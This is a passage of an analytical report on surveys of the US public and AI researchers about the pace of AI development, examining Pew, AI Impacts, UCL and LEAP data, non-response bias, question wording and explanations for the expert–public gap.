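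Americans have not become more comfortable with AI, even though more of them say they know about it. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers 3,152 adults surveyed in June and shows a similar rise, from 60% in 2025 to 68%. Over that year, trust in AI stayed low and optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy fell.

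### Using AI while wanting it to slow down

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, including 66% of people under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. But people in every age group were about equally likely to say AI was advancing too quickly. At least 27% of people under 30 must have both used chatbots and thought AI was moving too fast. The share would be about 40% if the two were unrelated.

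Using AI is poor evidence that someone is happy with its pace. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work, and some may feel they have no choice if their colleagues do. People can also find a chatbot useful and still worry about where the technology is heading.

Regular users seem more favourable to AI than other people. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 46% of AI users trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, though more of them supported some form of regulation. The age pattern may therefore hide a difference between users and non-users of the same age.

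People also distinguish between using AI and relying on it alone. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. Most people who want both would have no reason to stop using AI, but they might well want it to advance slowly enough for humans to keep checking its work.

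### How much the issue matters

A majority can hold an opinion for years without voting on it. Ideally, pollsters measure an issue's salience by asking an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, and counting how many people raise the issue themselves. A less demanding method is to ask people to pick the issues that concern them most from a list.

GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. That is high for an issue few politicians discussed five years ago, but respondents chose from a list that included AI and were asked about the future. People who expect AI to be a major problem by 2031 may still vote this year on other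 issues, such as food prices.

Concern about AI may also have had limited political effect because voters who want it to slow down have no obvious party to support. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI, but some of the rest may have disliked him for unrelated reasons.

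Some people also doubt that anyone can slow AI down. In Bryson Gillette's survey, three quarters of adults expected companies to develop expert-level AI, although most opposed its development under current conditions. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who took part in AP-NORC's poll, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks but told reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People who feel this way may hold strong views about AI without acting on them.

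### Concern in other countries

Most of the evidence on public views about the pace of AI comes from the United States. Surveys in other countries mostly measure general feelings about AI, but they can still show whether worry is limited to rich or English-speaking countries.

In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. Outside the United States, it surveyed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April. Futurism reported that concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil, so high concern extends beyond rich, English-speaking countries. In every country, at most 30% of adults were mainly excited.

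People in poorer countries may also have had less reason to form a view. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, so worry could grow in poorer countries as AI becomes more familiar. In the Ipsos surveys compiled by Stanford HAI, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only 2. The rise in nervousness was the largest of any country covered.

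Optimism remained very high in China and Indonesia, so the spread of AI does not make people pessimistic everywhere. The newer Public First survey covered 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam as well as richer ones, but an average across all of them cannot show where people worry most. Even a ranking of countries would not show whether people want AI to slow down. Many people in China could be excited about AI and still want it to advance more slowly, so pollsters would have to ask them about speed.

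## How far surveys of AI researchers can be trusted

Pollsters can sample the US public at random because the Postal Service's address file covers at least 90% of the population. No comparable list of AI researchers exists, so survey teams build their own lists and email the people on them, most of whom never reply. The resulting surveys are good enough to show that experts were much more positive about AI than the public was in 2024, but not to settle whether most researchers want AI to slow down.

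### Whom the lists include and leave out

Three surveys supply most of the evidence on experts' views, and each team started from a different list.

| Survey | People on the list | Emailed | Replies analysed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, US only | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% |
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | Authors of 2022 papers at five conferences and in one journal | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% |
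| O’Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, January 2020 to February 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

The 15% leaves out 1,607 email addresses that did not work, while the other two percentages count everyone the teams emailed.

Pew's and AI Impacts' lists of conferences have only two in common: NeurIPS and the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Pew left out ICML and ICLR, which rank with NeurIPS as the top machine learning conferences. AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which Pew included. Pew's survey is therefore more likely to include someone who studies discrimination by hiring software, and AI Impacts' survey is more likely to include someone who designs training algorithms.

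UCL's list is the broadest, but every author on it had the same chance of an invitation, whether a student who helped with one paper in 2020 or a professor with fifty papers. The survey was also only in English, which may have discouraged some researchers in China and elsewhere.

Another option is to survey the members of a professional body. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In the UCL survey, 51% thought AGI was inevitable. Both results could be true of the same people, since AGI might arrive by some other method. But a journalist who had only one of these results would describe the field as sceptical or confident depending on which it was.

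All three lists in the table depend on people publishing papers or speaking at conferences, so they are worst at reaching the staff of frontier companies, who may spend years on models that their employers keep secret. About 213 of Pew's respondents worked for private companies, but these could include banks and start-ups, and Pew did not report results for frontier companies separately. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement cannot fill this gap, because its signatories were self-selected.

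This omission matters more for some questions than for others. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of experts at private companies were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of those at universities, so a sample with more company staff would have given nearly the same result. But 60% of the university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the company experts. If the sample had contained equal numbers of each group, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 55%.

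The opinions of staff at other companies may also be a poor guide to those of staff at frontier AI companies, whose inside knowledge and financial stake could influence them in opposite directions.

### Chance error in the Pew comparison

The margin of error that news reports usually give for a poll covers only chance variation in a random sample. For a share *p* among *n* people, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Pew found that 51% of 5,410 members of the public and 15% of 1,013 experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The margins are 1.3 points for the public and 2.2 points for the experts. The margin for the 36-point gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.6 points.

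Weighting slightly increases chance error because some people's answers count more than others'. Pew's published margin for the public, which includes this effect, is 1.6 points. Using it raises the margin for the gap to only about 2.7 points. Combining it with Pew's published margin for experts would give 3.5 points, but the expert margin is calculated for an answer near 50%, where chance error is largest. Allowing only for chance error, the gap is therefore roughly between 33 and 39 points.

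For the experts, even this margin is only partly meaningful, because Pew emailed everyone on its list whose address it could find rather than drawing a random sample. The results could be misleading if the experts who were left off the list or didn't reply hold different views from those who answered, and the formula accounts for neither problem.

Still, selection bias would have to be extreme to remove this gap. About 87% of the experts Pew emailed did not take part. For the full list to have been as worried as the public, about 56% of those missing experts would have had to be more concerned than excited, nearly four times the share among those who replied. It seems unlikely that people that worried about AI would be so much less willing to answer a survey about it. A smaller bias is plausible. If 30% of the missing experts were more concerned than excited, the true gap would be about 23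 points.

### People who do not reply

Questions about pace are more vulnerable because researchers' answers are more evenly split. In mid-2024, about 40% of the researchers in the UCL survey disagreed that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", while 29% agreed.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 researchers they invited, 7,595 started and 5,318 finished, so three in ten dropped out partway. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, so the published results come from 4.3% of the people invited.

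The share of all invited researchers who would reject maximum speed is an average of the shares among those who replied and those who did not, weighted by the size of each group. If, for illustration, only 25% of those who did not reply would have rejected it, the overall share would be 0.043 × 40% + 0.957 × 25%, or about 26%. If 55% of them would have rejected it, the overall share would be about 54%. The survey result is therefore compatible with either about a quarter or more than half of the invited researchers opposing maximum speed.

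In the first case, the published figure would be wrong by about 14 points. Having 4,260 people answer the question limits chance error to about 1.5 points, but it does little to reduce this larger error. The error would also exceed the 11-point lead that opponents of maximum speed had over supporters, so the survey cannot show which side was larger among all the researchers invited.

Nobody knows how the researchers who did not take part would have answered. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in questions like theirs are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. Researchers who worry about the effects of AI seem more likely to answer such a survey than those who just want to get on with their work, which would make the 40% too high. But some worried researchers may distrust surveys or be too busy with safety work to answer one, which would lower the figure.

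Katja Grace emphasizes response rates in her FAQ for AI Impacts, contrasting her survey's 15% with UCL's 4%. The 15% includes people who did not finish, while the 4% excludes some who did, so the figures are not quite comparable. Counting everyone who finished and no one else, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. AI Impacts still had a much higher rate, probably in part because it offered participants $50 and UCL offered nothing. AI Impacts had first tested the payment on a small group and found that it raised the response rate substantially.

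AI Impacts' higher response rate does little to reduce the possible error from non-response. If the people who reply differ from those who do not by 15 points, the error is about 14 points at UCL's response rate and 13 points at AI Impacts'. Whether the two groups differ at all matters much more, and AI Impacts has better evidence on that than UCL.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

When Grace and her colleagues released the results of their 2023 survey, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathered objections from several AI researchers, and the UCL team later added its own. Grace answered many of these criticisms in October 2025. The critics are right that the survey's forecasts are unreliable, but they have a weaker case that it exaggerated researchers' worries.

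#### The wording of the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In particular, some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers expect.

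This assumption can inflate an answer. Someone who sees a 50% chance of such a machine, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it exists, would answer 10% even though their overall estimate is 5% (ignoring any danger from weaker AI). But Grace and colleagues included the assumption in only one of their four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, and the median answers to the other three were the same or higher.

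A survey that keeps mentioning extinction might also frighten people into giving higher estimates of risk. Grace replies that half of the respondents rated ordinary risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That gives some protection, but only for that half. If the questions made people more anxious, though, they should also have inflated support for slower progress. Only about a third of respondents wanted slower progress, so correcting for this bias would put researchers further from the public on pace.

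Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. His objection is a good reason not to base safety rules on the answers, since regulators need to know whether to guard against engineered viruses or uncontrollable software. But it gives less reason to doubt that the respondents were worried, because people can sensibly think a technology is dangerous without knowing exactly how it will cause harm.

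Grace concedes that the questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. The results therefore did not fully support the headlines about wiping out humanity.

#### The sponsors

AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2023 survey. Some researchers suspect that this funding influenced the questions, and O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

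Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money went to paying respondents, which she did to reduce bias. Her reply addresses the suggestion that her team skewed the results, but funders could still have a subtler influence by choosing teams that already find extinction the most interesting subject and so ask about it more than others would.

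The sponsors could more easily have influenced the questions than the answers. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, and the questions and anonymised data are public, so critics can check the results. Other surveys have also found concern, though somewhat less, so the sponsors did not create the worry, but AI Impacts' figures may be on the high side. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which a largely different team questioned authors from two of the same conferences. The median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They also cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by 2100.

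#### The demand for forecasts

The UCL team mainly objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they could predict the future. Dietterich doubts that most respondents were carefully analysing risks, and the survey's own results support both criticisms.

Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of machines reaching this point for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116, a difference of 69 years.

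Whether a question supplied years or probabilities also made a large difference to the answers. Half of the respondents received probabilities and had to supply the years, such as how long it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of mastering every task. The other half received years and had to supply the probabilities, such as the chance of this happening within 20 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and her colleagues had divided people at random, so real differences of opinion are very unlikely to explain the gap.

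The forecast that AI will overtake people in 2047 is therefore too unreliable to plan around. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough but defends collecting them. Her reason is that people often said nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and the survey showed this was false. She is right about that, because even a poor prediction can be good evidence of what the person making it believes.

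The UCL team also objects that probabilities hide the variety of researchers' views. This objection applies mainly to reports that give only the median. In the full results, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

If researchers' answers about dates can double with a small change in the question, their answers about pace might also depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues reported only one version of their pace question, so their results cannot show how much the wording affects the answers.

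#### Who took part

The AI Impacts survey would be misleading if researchers worried about human extinction were more likely than others to take it. To prevent this, AI Impacts tried describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

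Some people did leave earlier, as Dietterich did. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them, which would be roughly 490 people. If all of them thought an extremely bad outcome was less than 5% likely, including them would lower the share of researchers putting it at 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. The real effect was almost certainly smaller, since many of these people probably left for other reasons, such as lack of time.

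Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction was not an obvious reason for them to take part, but their median estimate of its likelihood was also 5%. Only about one in ten respondents said the subject particularly interested them, so there were too few safety specialists to produce the result alone.

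Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not respond to her survey invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that people who respond have less email to answer or are keen to be heard, and so tend to be more junior. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also criticised the survey for leaving out the ethics conferences. Including them would have been fairer to researchers who study present harms, but these conferences are small compared with NeurIPS, so the averages would probably have changed very little.

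These checks give good reason to believe that a typical AI author in 2023 saw a small but real risk of catastrophe. Grace's FAQ does not apply them to the question about pace. Respondents who had thought little about advanced AI may have agreed with the others about extinction but disagreed with them about pace.

### Different years, countries and words

Even a perfect survey of researchers can misstate their gap with the public if the public answered a different question at another time. In October 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. In the September 2026 poll that Labow reported, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 29 points more. But the AIMS survey found that only 49% of US adults thought AI was moving too fast in 2023, 14 points more than the researchers' figure. About half of the apparent gap may therefore be due to three years of change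 in public opinion.

The researcher survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 largely avoids this problem, because the report came out less than six weeks after AP-NORC finished its poll. The difference in wording is still a problem, because favouring a slowdown is a stronger position than saying that AI is developing "too fast".

Comparing people in different countries can also make a national difference look like a difference between researchers and the public. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other researchers did, and gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction. In a comparison between a worldwide sample of researchers and the US public, some of the gap would reflect where people grew up.

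Three surveys from 2023 show how wording affects answers about AI and jobs. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern that automation would leave most people "economically powerless". Grace and colleagues compare this with two polls of the American public. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment. The researchers' figure is 3 points lower than the first and 21 points lower than the second. Grace and colleagues suggest that the severity of the scenarios explains some of the variation, since people may consider extreme outcomes less likely.

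People can also interpret the same survey question differently. O'Donovan and his co-authors warn that researchers probably have a more technical understanding of the terms in their survey. When asked about "AI", a voter might think of a chatbot, while a researcher might think of software that predicts protein shapes. They could then give different answers about how fast AI is developing even if they agree about both technologies.

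### How to design a sound comparison

A better survey would sample university researchers, staff at frontier companies and staff at other companies separately, and publish the results for each group. If the results were combined, the answers of many doctoral students could obscure the views of the far fewer people who build the strongest models. Frontier companies could invite a random sample of their technical staff, and an independent polling firm could collect the answers so that no employer could see them.

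The team should then invite fewer people and try harder to reach them. Suppose it picked 2,000 researchers at random and persuaded 1,200 to take part, using payments, phone calls and a very short questionnaire. Chance error would be about 3 points, twice that of the UCL survey. But if those who did not reply differed from those who did by 15 points, the error from non-response would fall from about 14 points to 6. A 60% response rate would be hard to achieve, but even 40% would cut that error to 9 points.

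The team should also find out how researchers who don't respond differ from those who do. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to take part. She says AI Impacts spent around $100,000 on rewards for the 2023 survey. The same sum would pay $500 each to 200 people chosen at random from those who ignored the first invitation. Their answers would have a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to detect a difference of 15 points.

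A survey comparing researchers with the public should ask both groups the same questions, in the same country and the same weeks, and let both answer "not sure". It should ask about the development of more capable models separately from the use of AI in workplaces and public services. It should also ask whether people would want a slowdown if every company and country took part, and whether they would want one if only their own country did. A researcher who wants a slowdown only if everyone takes part is worried about losing a race, and current surveys cannot distinguish that researcher from someone who is happy with the pace.

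Giving random halves of each group different wordings would show how much the answers depend on wording. Questions about pace should come before any mention of extinction, so that nobody can blame the results on fear the survey created. AI Impacts and the UCL team could write the questionnaire together, since each would quickly spot wording that favoured the other's view. If they then surveyed the same researchers each year, they could tell whether individuals had changed their minds, which comparing the 2023, 2024 and 2026 surveys cannot show.

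## Why researchers and the public differ

Flaws in the surveys are unlikely to explain why Pew's experts were so much more hopeful about AI than the public in 2024. The two groups may differ in what they know, who they are, what they stand to gain, whom they trust or how fast they expect AI to advance. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions about who should worry most.

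### Knowledge

The simplest explanation, which many researchers accept, is that the public worries because it understands AI less well. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey attributed people's concerns about future risks largely to misunderstandings. O'Donovan and colleagues found that similar shares of researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists understand them best.

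Sociologists use the term "deficit model" for the idea that public mistrust comes from a lack of knowledge. They have criticised the model for decades, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe it as flawed. One objection is that technical facts cannot settle whether a benefit is worth a risk, or whether the people in charge deserve trust.

Another possible explanation is that people with little scientific training may know things that experts have missed. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident landed on their hills. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but the restrictions lasted for years, partly because the scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would behave in peaty upland soil as it does in clay. The farmers knew less physics, but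 they had good reasons to doubt the scientists' advice.

If ignorance causes worry, people who know more about AI should worry less. In polls of the American public, they do by some measures of knowledge but not by others.

Some support for the deficit model comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members regularly make forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of LEAP's experts and 42% of its public members, surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew's figures in 2024 were 56% and 17%, so the two groups of experts were almost equally hopeful, but LEAP's public was far more hopeful than Pew's.

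LEAP's public members think about AI much more than most people do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically spent 29 minutes on each survey and that some had made forecasts for earlier studies. Thinking hard about AI may have made them more hopeful, but people already interested in technology are also more likely to join such a panel. Nine months of forecasting hardly changed the public members' estimates of how important AI will be, which suggests that who joins matters more than the effect of thinking about AI.

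### What experts know about AI safety

AI experts also have gaps in their knowledge, and filling those gaps might make some experts more worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey of 111 people, mostly academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS.

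All the respondents knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but many did not know basic ideas from AI safety. One such idea is "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

Respondents who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

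Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is the deficit model again, except that experts are the ones who supposedly know too little, and learning more would make them more worried.

The evidence for this version is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in this belief. Worry may also lead researchers to read more about safety. About one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and they could have produced much of the correlation, since they know the terms from their work and were far more concerned than the others.

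Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 respondents reached the experiment, about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is a poor substitute for knowing a subject well.

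The experts' views were more closely tied to how they pictured future AI. Some saw it as a tool that people can control and others as an agent that might resist control, and the two groups tended to prefer different paces. Field asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of the experts, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon but not that fast, 42% "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never. Those who answered "soon" agreed more that people can always turn AI off, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for those who answered "never".

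### Men and women among the experts

The experts may also be more hopeful because about three quarters of those Pew surveyed were men, and men were more hopeful than women among both the experts and the public. The table shows the shares who told McClain and colleagues in 2024 that they expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

| Group | Men | Women | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
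| Experts | 63% | 36% | 27 |
| Public | 22% | 12% | 10 |
| Experts minus public (points) | 41 | 24 | |

If the experts had included equal numbers of men and women, their overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, since it was 63% among men and 36% among women. The gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39, so the surplus of men accounts for roughly a sixth of the gap.

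If the public instead had the experts' mix of men and women, its figure would be 0.74 × 22% + 0.26 × 12%, or about 19%, and the gap would be 37 points. Sex therefore explains between 2 and 7 points of the gap, depending on which group's mix changes.

Female experts were still three times as likely to be hopeful as women in the general public, and more likely to be hopeful than men in that group. But the gap between men and women was much larger among experts, so whatever makes people in AI hopeful seems to affect men more.

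One possible reason is that women in the field see AI as something men have designed for themselves. Among the experts, 75% thought that AI's designers take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought so of women's views. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. Women may also be more likely to work on AI's social effects, which would explain some of the difference.

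Experts also differ from the public in education, income and other ways that could affect their views. Graduates in Britain were much less likely than other people to see no benefit from AI in their own lives. Comparing experts with other people of similar education and income would probably show a smaller gap than Pew found.

### What people stand to gain or lose

Researchers may be hopeful because they expect to gain from AI, while other people expect to lose work or control over their lives. In Pew's survey, only 15% of experts thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them personally, compared with 43% of the public. Experts and the public also differed more on whether AI would benefit them personally (a 52-point gap) than on whether it would benefit the country (39 points), which fits this explanation. Among the seven harms Pew named, they differed most on job loss.

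In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 international experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and held developers and those who govern AI most responsible. People often object more to a risk that someone else imposes on them than to an equally large one they choose.

If self-interest shapes opinion, people who work for companies should think better of the companies developing AI. Pew's results fit this prediction, with 39% of experts at companies distrusting AI companies, compared with 60% of those at universities. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were also more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks.

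People in industry and academia may also differ in how fast they want AGI. In Field's survey, 36% of people in industry wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. But only 18 respondents worked in industry, so two or three people could account for the difference.

Where researchers worked made much less difference to their hopes and fears about AI itself. Pew's experts at companies were almost as likely as those at universities to be mainly concerned about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were slightly more likely than others to name jobs as their main worry (9% against 7%), and also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%). People trying to protect their employers' reputations would be unlikely to choose these answers.

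LEAP's expert groups also made similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on how far AI will advance and spread. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Each group had fewer than 100 members, so the survey could have missed moderate differences. Still, the results give little support to the idea that company staff predict fast progress because such predictions suit their employers.

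University researchers also benefit from interest in AI, which brings them grants, students and job offers. A fairer test is to ask people who follow AI closely but do not work on it. LEAP includes superforecasters, people whose predictions, mostly about world politics, have proved unusually accurate. Of these, 69.8% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a larger share than among the experts, so optimism clearly does not require a career in AI. But superforecasters may be better educated and more secure than most people, and so have less to fear from losing a job.

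### Trust in companies and governments

A person can welcome AI and still distrust the people who control it. Distrust does not appear to explain the gap, because experts had only slightly more confidence in companies and the government than the public did in 2024. The share with little or no confidence was 4 points higher among the public than among experts for companies and 9 points higher for the government. Both differences are far smaller than the 36-point gap in general feeling about AI.

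Among experts, distrust of companies does not necessarily lead to pessimism about AI, which also counts against this explanation. Experts at universities were 21 percentage points more likely than those at companies to distrust the companies, but only 3 points more likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

Distrust explains where the two groups agree better than where they differ. In 2024, nearly equal shares of both groups feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI. Most of the researchers in the UCL survey thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities, and two thirds thought people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Someone can hold these views and still have high hopes for AI in medicine or science.

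The same level of distrust may affect the two groups differently. A researcher who doubts a company's claims can test its model, choose another one or publish a criticism. A call-centre worker whose employer has just bought the model has fewer options, and might reasonably want more time before the next one arrives. Pew's data do not show whether distrust makes people want a slower pace.

### How fast people expect AI to advance

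If people say AI is moving too fast because they expect more dramatic progress than experts do, their forecasts should be bolder than experts' forecasts. LEAP is a good test of this because it gives both groups the same precisely defined questions and bases part of their pay on accuracy. The panel for its first three surveys, in 2025, included 339 experts.

Murphy and colleagues analysed 68 forecasts about AI's capabilities, effects or spread. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of them and significantly more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, self-driving vehicles provided about 0.3% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12%. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity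 or the car, compared with 43% for the public.

The two groups' answers overlap a lot, which these averages don't show. Across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 16%. This measure considers every possible pair of one expert and one member of the public. It is the share of pairs in which the expert expects more progress, minus the share in which the expert expects less. If there were no ties, a delta of 16% would mean that the expert expected more progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%.

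Poor understanding of the questions does not seem to explain why the public expects slower progress. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

The 2026 survey found a similar difference. The median expert expected an AI model to complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate, by 2030. The public's median was 2037. Both groups may have underestimated the pace of progress. The public expected models to complete three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and one model had passed that mark by 8 May, before the survey closed.

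The public did, however, give a slightly higher chance than experts to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030 (26% against 23%). But LEAP had asked people to predict which scenario its panellists would choose in 2030, so some respondents may have been guessing at other people's opinions. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after criticism of how it had presented the answers.

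The public mostly expects slower progress than experts do, yet worries more. This makes sense if "too fast" means faster than people can adapt. Someone who expects modest progress may still think schools or courts cannot cope with it. The public also seems to see less harm in a delay than experts do. In a LEAP survey on how many people will die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, the public expected a smaller difference in deaths between slow and rapid AI progress than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

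The public also considers some disasters less likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. People can evidently worry about AI without expecting a disaster of this kind, perhaps because they are thinking of their jobs or their children's schooling.

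People who agree on how fast AI will progress might still disagree about its consequences. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a pilot study with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts gave median chances above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5%. When METR asked both groups to assume that AI progress had tripled in speed, their estimates rose but the gap remained. The study was very small and did not include the public, so it is only weak evidence that experts and the public would still disagree if they agreed on speed.

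### Closeness to the technology

Experts could also be more hopeful simply because they work closely with AI. However, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and people who know little about it to fear it.

His alternative comes partly from research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. People who make a technology know its weaknesses, so they are fairly uncertain about it. People one step away, such as managers who rely on the makers' reports, are more certain. Uncertainty is highest among people who feel alienated from the technology or prefer a rival, as supporters of bomber aircraft did with missiles. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident middle group forms the trough.

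Applied to AI, this predicts that the people who train the strongest models will have more doubts than the executives, consultants and engineers who use them. Pew's broad category of experts included many people from the second group, which might help to explain the experts' optimism in 2024. The prediction would also fit the public warnings from frontier company staff in 2026, although AI had progressed much further by then.

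O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports this view because it found a wide range of hopes and fears among researchers. But people in a group can disagree widely while each is quite sure of their own opinion. Measuring each person's uncertainty would be better, as LEAP does by collecting a range as well as a best guess.

Murphy and colleagues found that individuals' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts and 37% in the public's. The rest came from disagreement between people. The public's lower share could mean that its members are more sure of their own forecasts than experts are, or only that they disagree with each other more.

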